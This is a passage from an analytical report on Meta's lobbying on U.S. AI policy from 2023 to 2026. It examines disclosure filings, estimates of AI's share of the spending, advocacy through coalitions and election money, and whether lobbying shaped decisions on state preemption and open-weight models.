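Feiner's article on the record quarter does not mention AI. Issue One's analyses of 2024 mention AI when discussing OpenAI and Microsoft, but not as a reason for Meta's spending. Bloomberg Government singled out Meta's lobbying on children's online privacy.

Axios and Transformer gave AI more attention. In its review of the year, Axios (2025) wrote that AI had "dominated the agenda" and listed the debate over open and closed models among the subjects technology companies lobbied on. Axios was describing the whole industry and did not say that AI caused Meta's increase. Transformer wrote specifically about Meta and said the company's lobbyists were probably promoting its opposition to many proposed AI rules. Neither Meta nor its outside firms gave Transformer an on-the-record comment.

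## How much of the lobbying concerned AI, and whether it changed policy

In early 2024 Meta lobbied on a few AI bills and also held "continued conversations on artificial intelligence", a phrase Transformer quoted from the first-quarter disclosures. The phrase does not specify what Meta asked officials to do. Meta's 2025 reports use the same words in a list of technology issues that also includes bullying, copyright piracy and human trafficking.

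### AI in the filings

Jeffries Strategies, an outside firm, began lobbying for Meta in October 2022. Its report for the first quarter of 2023, in ProPublica's database, doesn't mention AI. The firm first disclosed conversations about AI in its next report, which already described them as "continued." Jeffries first listed the AI Labeling Act, a Senate bill to make companies label AI-generated content, at the end of 2023 and listed it again in early 2024.

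Meta's other firms named little more. Rick Dearborn, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, lobbies for Meta at a firm called Mindset. ProPublica's *Lobbying Relationship* page for Dearborn's team lists the AI Labeling Act and a resolution by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, urging Congress to focus on AI. A similar ProPublica page, apparently for the firm Avoq, lists no AI bill up to about April 2024, although Avoq had the largest contract of the firms that disclosed AI lobbying. Transformer also found Meta lobbying on bills about deceptive AI and about whether Section 230 should cover AI. (Section 230 is the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.)

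Meta named more AI bills in later lobbying reports. Its reports published by the U.S. Senate list no bill with AI in its title for the first quarter of 2025 and three bills mainly about AI for the next quarter. Its report for the first quarter of 2026, as reproduced by the investment-data site Quiver Quantitative (2026), lists nine.

| Report | Bills mainly about AI |
|---|---|
| Jeffries, January–March 2023 | None, and no mention of AI |
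| Jeffries, April–September 2023 | None, only "continued conversations" |
| Jeffries, October 2023–March 2024 | AI Labeling Act |
| Meta, January–March 2025 | None, only "continued conversations" |
| Meta, April–June 2025 | NO FAKES Act, AI Whistleblower Protection Act, RISE Act |
| Meta, January–March 2026 | The same three, plus the SANDBOX, GAIN AI, SAFE BOTs, AWARE, AI for Main Street and AI Fraud Accountability Acts |

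These bills have little in common. The RISE Act would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed more about their models, while the SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules. The NO FAKES Act concerns digital copies of people's voices and faces, and the GAIN AI Act concerns exports of AI chips. Meta had obvious reasons to support some of these bills and oppose others, but its reports don't show which ones it supported or opposed.

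In the second quarter of 2025 Meta also listed H.R. 1, Trump's tax and spending bill, without specifying which part interested it. One version of the bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Meta listed the bill under computing rather than tax, which suggests that it did so at least partly because of this provision.

Open-source and open-weight models do not appear in any of the reports in the table or in the wording that Transformer quoted. Meta may well have raised them in its conversations about AI, or under "export controls", which it listed among its trade issues in 2025, but the filings are no evidence that it did. Axios linked the open-versus-closed debate only to the industry as a whole. Transformer covered only the first quarter of 2024, so a bill on open models could appear in one of Meta's later reports for that year. Meta links to all four of its 2024 reports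 on its political engagement page.

Even in 2026, AI bills were a minority of the roughly 40 that Meta listed in its first report of the year. About twice as many concerned children's safety. (The SAFE BOTs and AWARE Acts, on children's use of AI chatbots, count in both groups.) But AI lobbying is becoming harder to separate from other lobbying. Meta's energy entry covered renewable energy in 2025, and a year later it covered energy policy and permitting reform, which matter to a company building data centres for AI.

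### AI's share of the money

Transformer divided Meta's spending of $7.64 million in the first quarter of 2024 by whether the outside firms had listed AI:

| Recipient | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Seven outside firms that listed AI | $315,000 | 4.1% |
| 14 outside firms that did not | $631,250 | 8.3% |
| In-house lobbying | $6,693,750 | 87.6% |

At most, $7,008,750, or about 92% of the total, went to lobbying on AI. This figure excludes only the $631,250 and assumes that Meta's own staff and the seven firms worked on nothing else. The true share must be lower, because Meta's in-house report for that quarter also listed KOSA.

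The minimum Meta spent on AI lobbying could be lower than the $315,000 it paid the seven firms, about 4% of its total, because those firms also lobbied on other subjects. Meta paid Jeffries $45,000 that quarter, for example, and the firm's report lists encryption, data flows between Europe and the United States, and free trade agreements as well as AI. If AI took up a tenth of the seven firms' time, their AI work cost about $31,500, or 0.4% of Meta's total. AI could account for almost any share of Meta's in-house lobbying. Transformer said that "a substantial fraction" of it probably went on AI, but called its own method imperfect because companies don't have to break down their spending by issue.

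Based on the filings, AI's share could therefore be anywhere from just above zero to 92%, which is too wide a range to be useful. Narrowing it would take Meta's records, if it has any, of how its staff divided their time between issues.

Transformer found that none of Meta's outside lobbyists had worked on AI in the first quarter of 2023. Even if the whole $315,000 in outside fees was new money for AI, it would explain only about a tenth of the $3 million increase between those two quarters. Some of it was not new, since Jeffries charged $45,000 a quarter both before and after it began mentioning AI. If AI accounted for much of the 2024 record, the money must have gone on Meta's own staff.

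Transformer also counted 30 lobbyists with AI among their issues, half of them Meta employees and half at outside firms. Transformer called them an army, but a lobbyist's name on a report shows only that the person worked on some part of a broad issue area. In early 2025, Meta listed the same 14 employees for computing, which included AI, and for six other areas, including immigration and civil rights. Another 33 outside lobbyists worked for Meta at firms that did not list AI, so more than two-thirds of its outside lobbyists had no disclosed role in AI.

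The increase from no outside AI lobbyists to 15 in a year is evidence that Meta's priorities were changing. ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023, and by 2024 Congress had AI bills to lobby on. The increase is poor evidence of how much Meta spent on AI lobbying, because a firm could start listing AI without charging a larger fee. Mentions of AI in later reports are also a poor measure of spending. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta named nine AI bills but spent less than in the same quarter of 2025, when it named none.

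### Advocacy outside the lobbying total

Some of Meta's efforts to influence AI policy added little or nothing to its lobbying figure. Its comment to NTIA was exempt, and senior staff also argued in public. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called regulating AI research and development "incredibly counterproductive". In 2023 he signed a letter to the White House, organised by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, against President Biden's executive order on AI. The letter claimed that researchers had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, meaning that nobody can see how they reach their answers. According to Transformer, many leading experts strongly dispute this claim.

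Meta also works through other groups. Its list for 2025 includes the AI Alliance, which it founded with IBM in December 2023 to promote open AI development, and two other AI coalitions, AI Progress and the AI Infrastructure Coalition. It also names the American Edge Project, which campaigns against heavy regulation of American technology companies, under "third-party groups". Meta notes that working with a group doesn't mean endorsing all its positions. It publishes no amounts for any of them, and any money it gave them for public advertising would not appear in its lobbying total, so this spending could be trivial or could exceed Meta's entire outside lobbying bill.

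Election spending is larger and better documented, but it came after 2024. Meta set aside $65 million for the 2026 elections through two organisations that support state candidates. For comparison, Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political committee that got much of its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had $125 million. By February 2026 the committee's affiliates had spent more than $5.1 million on federal races, mostly on advertisements that didn't mention AI. Meta's money could affect state AI laws directly, but it would affect federal policy only indirectly, if at all.

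### Evidence that lobbying changed minds

In May 2024 Politico described a loosely coordinated campaign on AI, led by IBM and Meta. It also included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the billionaire Charles Koch. The campaigners argued that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Politico concluded that they had already caused important lawmakers to tone down their warnings.

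Its main example was Lieu. In 2023 he had said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI models and called for regulation. A year later he was co-chair of a House task force on AI and no longer convinced that Congress needed to crack down. He told Politico that before legislating, he would have to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop".

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He told Politico that requiring licences for the most advanced AI would be "the wrong path", and that his colleagues were becoming more realistic about the dangers.

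Meta was well placed to take part in such a campaign. Its lobbyists included two former aides to Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's work on AI, and a former legislative director for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, who had announced the task force. Others had worked for Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, who had just proposed an AI security bill.

Groups that wanted stricter rules had much less money. Two of them, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy, together spent about $187,500 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2024, less than Meta paid the seven firms that listed AI. Other large companies also lobbied on AI. Microsoft had 68 lobbyists registered on AI, more than twice as many as Meta, and Alphabet had 23, although eight of those worked only on self-driving cars.

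Lobbyists may also have had more influence than usual because the subject was new. According to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, AI lobbyists spent much of their time explaining how the technology works. Craig Albright, the chief lobbyist for The Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, said they were "pushing on an open door". If lawmakers learn about AI from the companies that build it, those companies can affect which risks lawmakers take seriously without asking for their votes.

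### Reasons for doubt

Politico described a change of tone after a lobbying campaign, but its account does not show that the campaign caused the change. Lawmakers had also had another year to study AI, and the disasters that some people feared had not happened. Senator Todd Young told Politico that people became more comfortable with the government's existing steps as they learned more about the models. Two months later, NTIA also found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights.

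Lobbying can work by supplying good arguments, so a lawmaker can be persuaded on the merits and influenced by lobbyists at the same time. Politico's evidence can't show whether Lieu and Obernolte would have reached the same view without the campaign. It is weaker still on Meta's own role, since the conversations Politico mentions were with "IBM and its allies".

Many other organisations also lobbied on AI. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants more regulation, found in *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023. Nearly 700 of them, a fifth of the total, worked for the technology industry, which implies roughly 3,500 overall. Meta's 30 would have been less than 1% of that total. This comparison probably understates Meta's importance, because a hospital group that lobbies on medical AI may have no view on open-weight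 models. But with so many lobbyists involved, it is difficult to credit any one company with the policy outcome.

Congress also rarely passes major technology laws, and Meta mostly wanted it not to impose new ones. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that Congress had not regulated AI "in any meaningful way" by early 2026. If, for example, that result was 90% likely without Meta's lobbying, the lobbying could have raised its probability by at most ten percentage points, and the result would be almost no evidence of whether the lobbying worked.

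Whether companies can get Congress to act is a better test of their influence, and record spending did not get two measures they supported through quickly. In 2025 the largest technology companies pushed for the ten-year ban on state AI regulation in H.R. 1, according to Issue One's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*. States that kept their power to regulate would have lost federal broadband money. Congress removed the provision after civil society groups and important lawmakers opposed it. Meta has also publicly called for app stores to verify users' ages. It reported lobbying on the App Store Accountability Act in the second quarter of 2025 and was still lobbying on it in early 2026.

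The White House has been more helpful to Meta. Later in 2025, Trump signed an executive order that tries to stop states from regulating AI. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Hires Former DOGE, Trump Election Lawyer as Lobbyist* (2026) reports that Meta paid Bill McGinley $120,000 for work in the second half of 2025 that included conversations with the White House. McGinley had been the top lawyer at Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. His filings for that period list the subject as technology companies and international trade. Another filing by his firm, in the U.S. Senate's database, covers a uniform federal AI policy and overriding state AI laws. This links a Meta lobbyist's work to a federal decision more closely than anything in the 2024 filings, but Trump's administration already favoured light regulation and other companies wanted the same order.

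Broader claims that lobbying succeeded have the same weakness. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories* credits lobbying for the industry's gains in 2025, when eight companies spent $71 million, more than a third of it Meta's. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* observes that changes in AI policy that year "mirrored the interests" of the biggest spenders. Lobbying could explain those changes, but so could an administration that already agreed with the companies.

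### Decisions on open-weight models

Federal decisions on open-weight models were also close to what Meta had asked for. In January 2025, about six months after NTIA's report, the outgoing Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May. Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, encouraged open-source and open-weight models and let developers decide whether to release them, which was very nearly what Meta had asked NTIA for.

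Two administrations that disagreed about much of AI policy both chose not to restrict open-weight models. Meta lobbied during both, so its influence could explain the agreement, but both administrations also had practical reasons for their choice. Export controls do little to contain files that anyone can download, and a ban would have angered the researchers, start-ups and civil liberties groups that had taken Meta's side. By the time of the Action Plan, China's open models had also become serious competitors, which could have persuaded officials who had never spoken to Meta.
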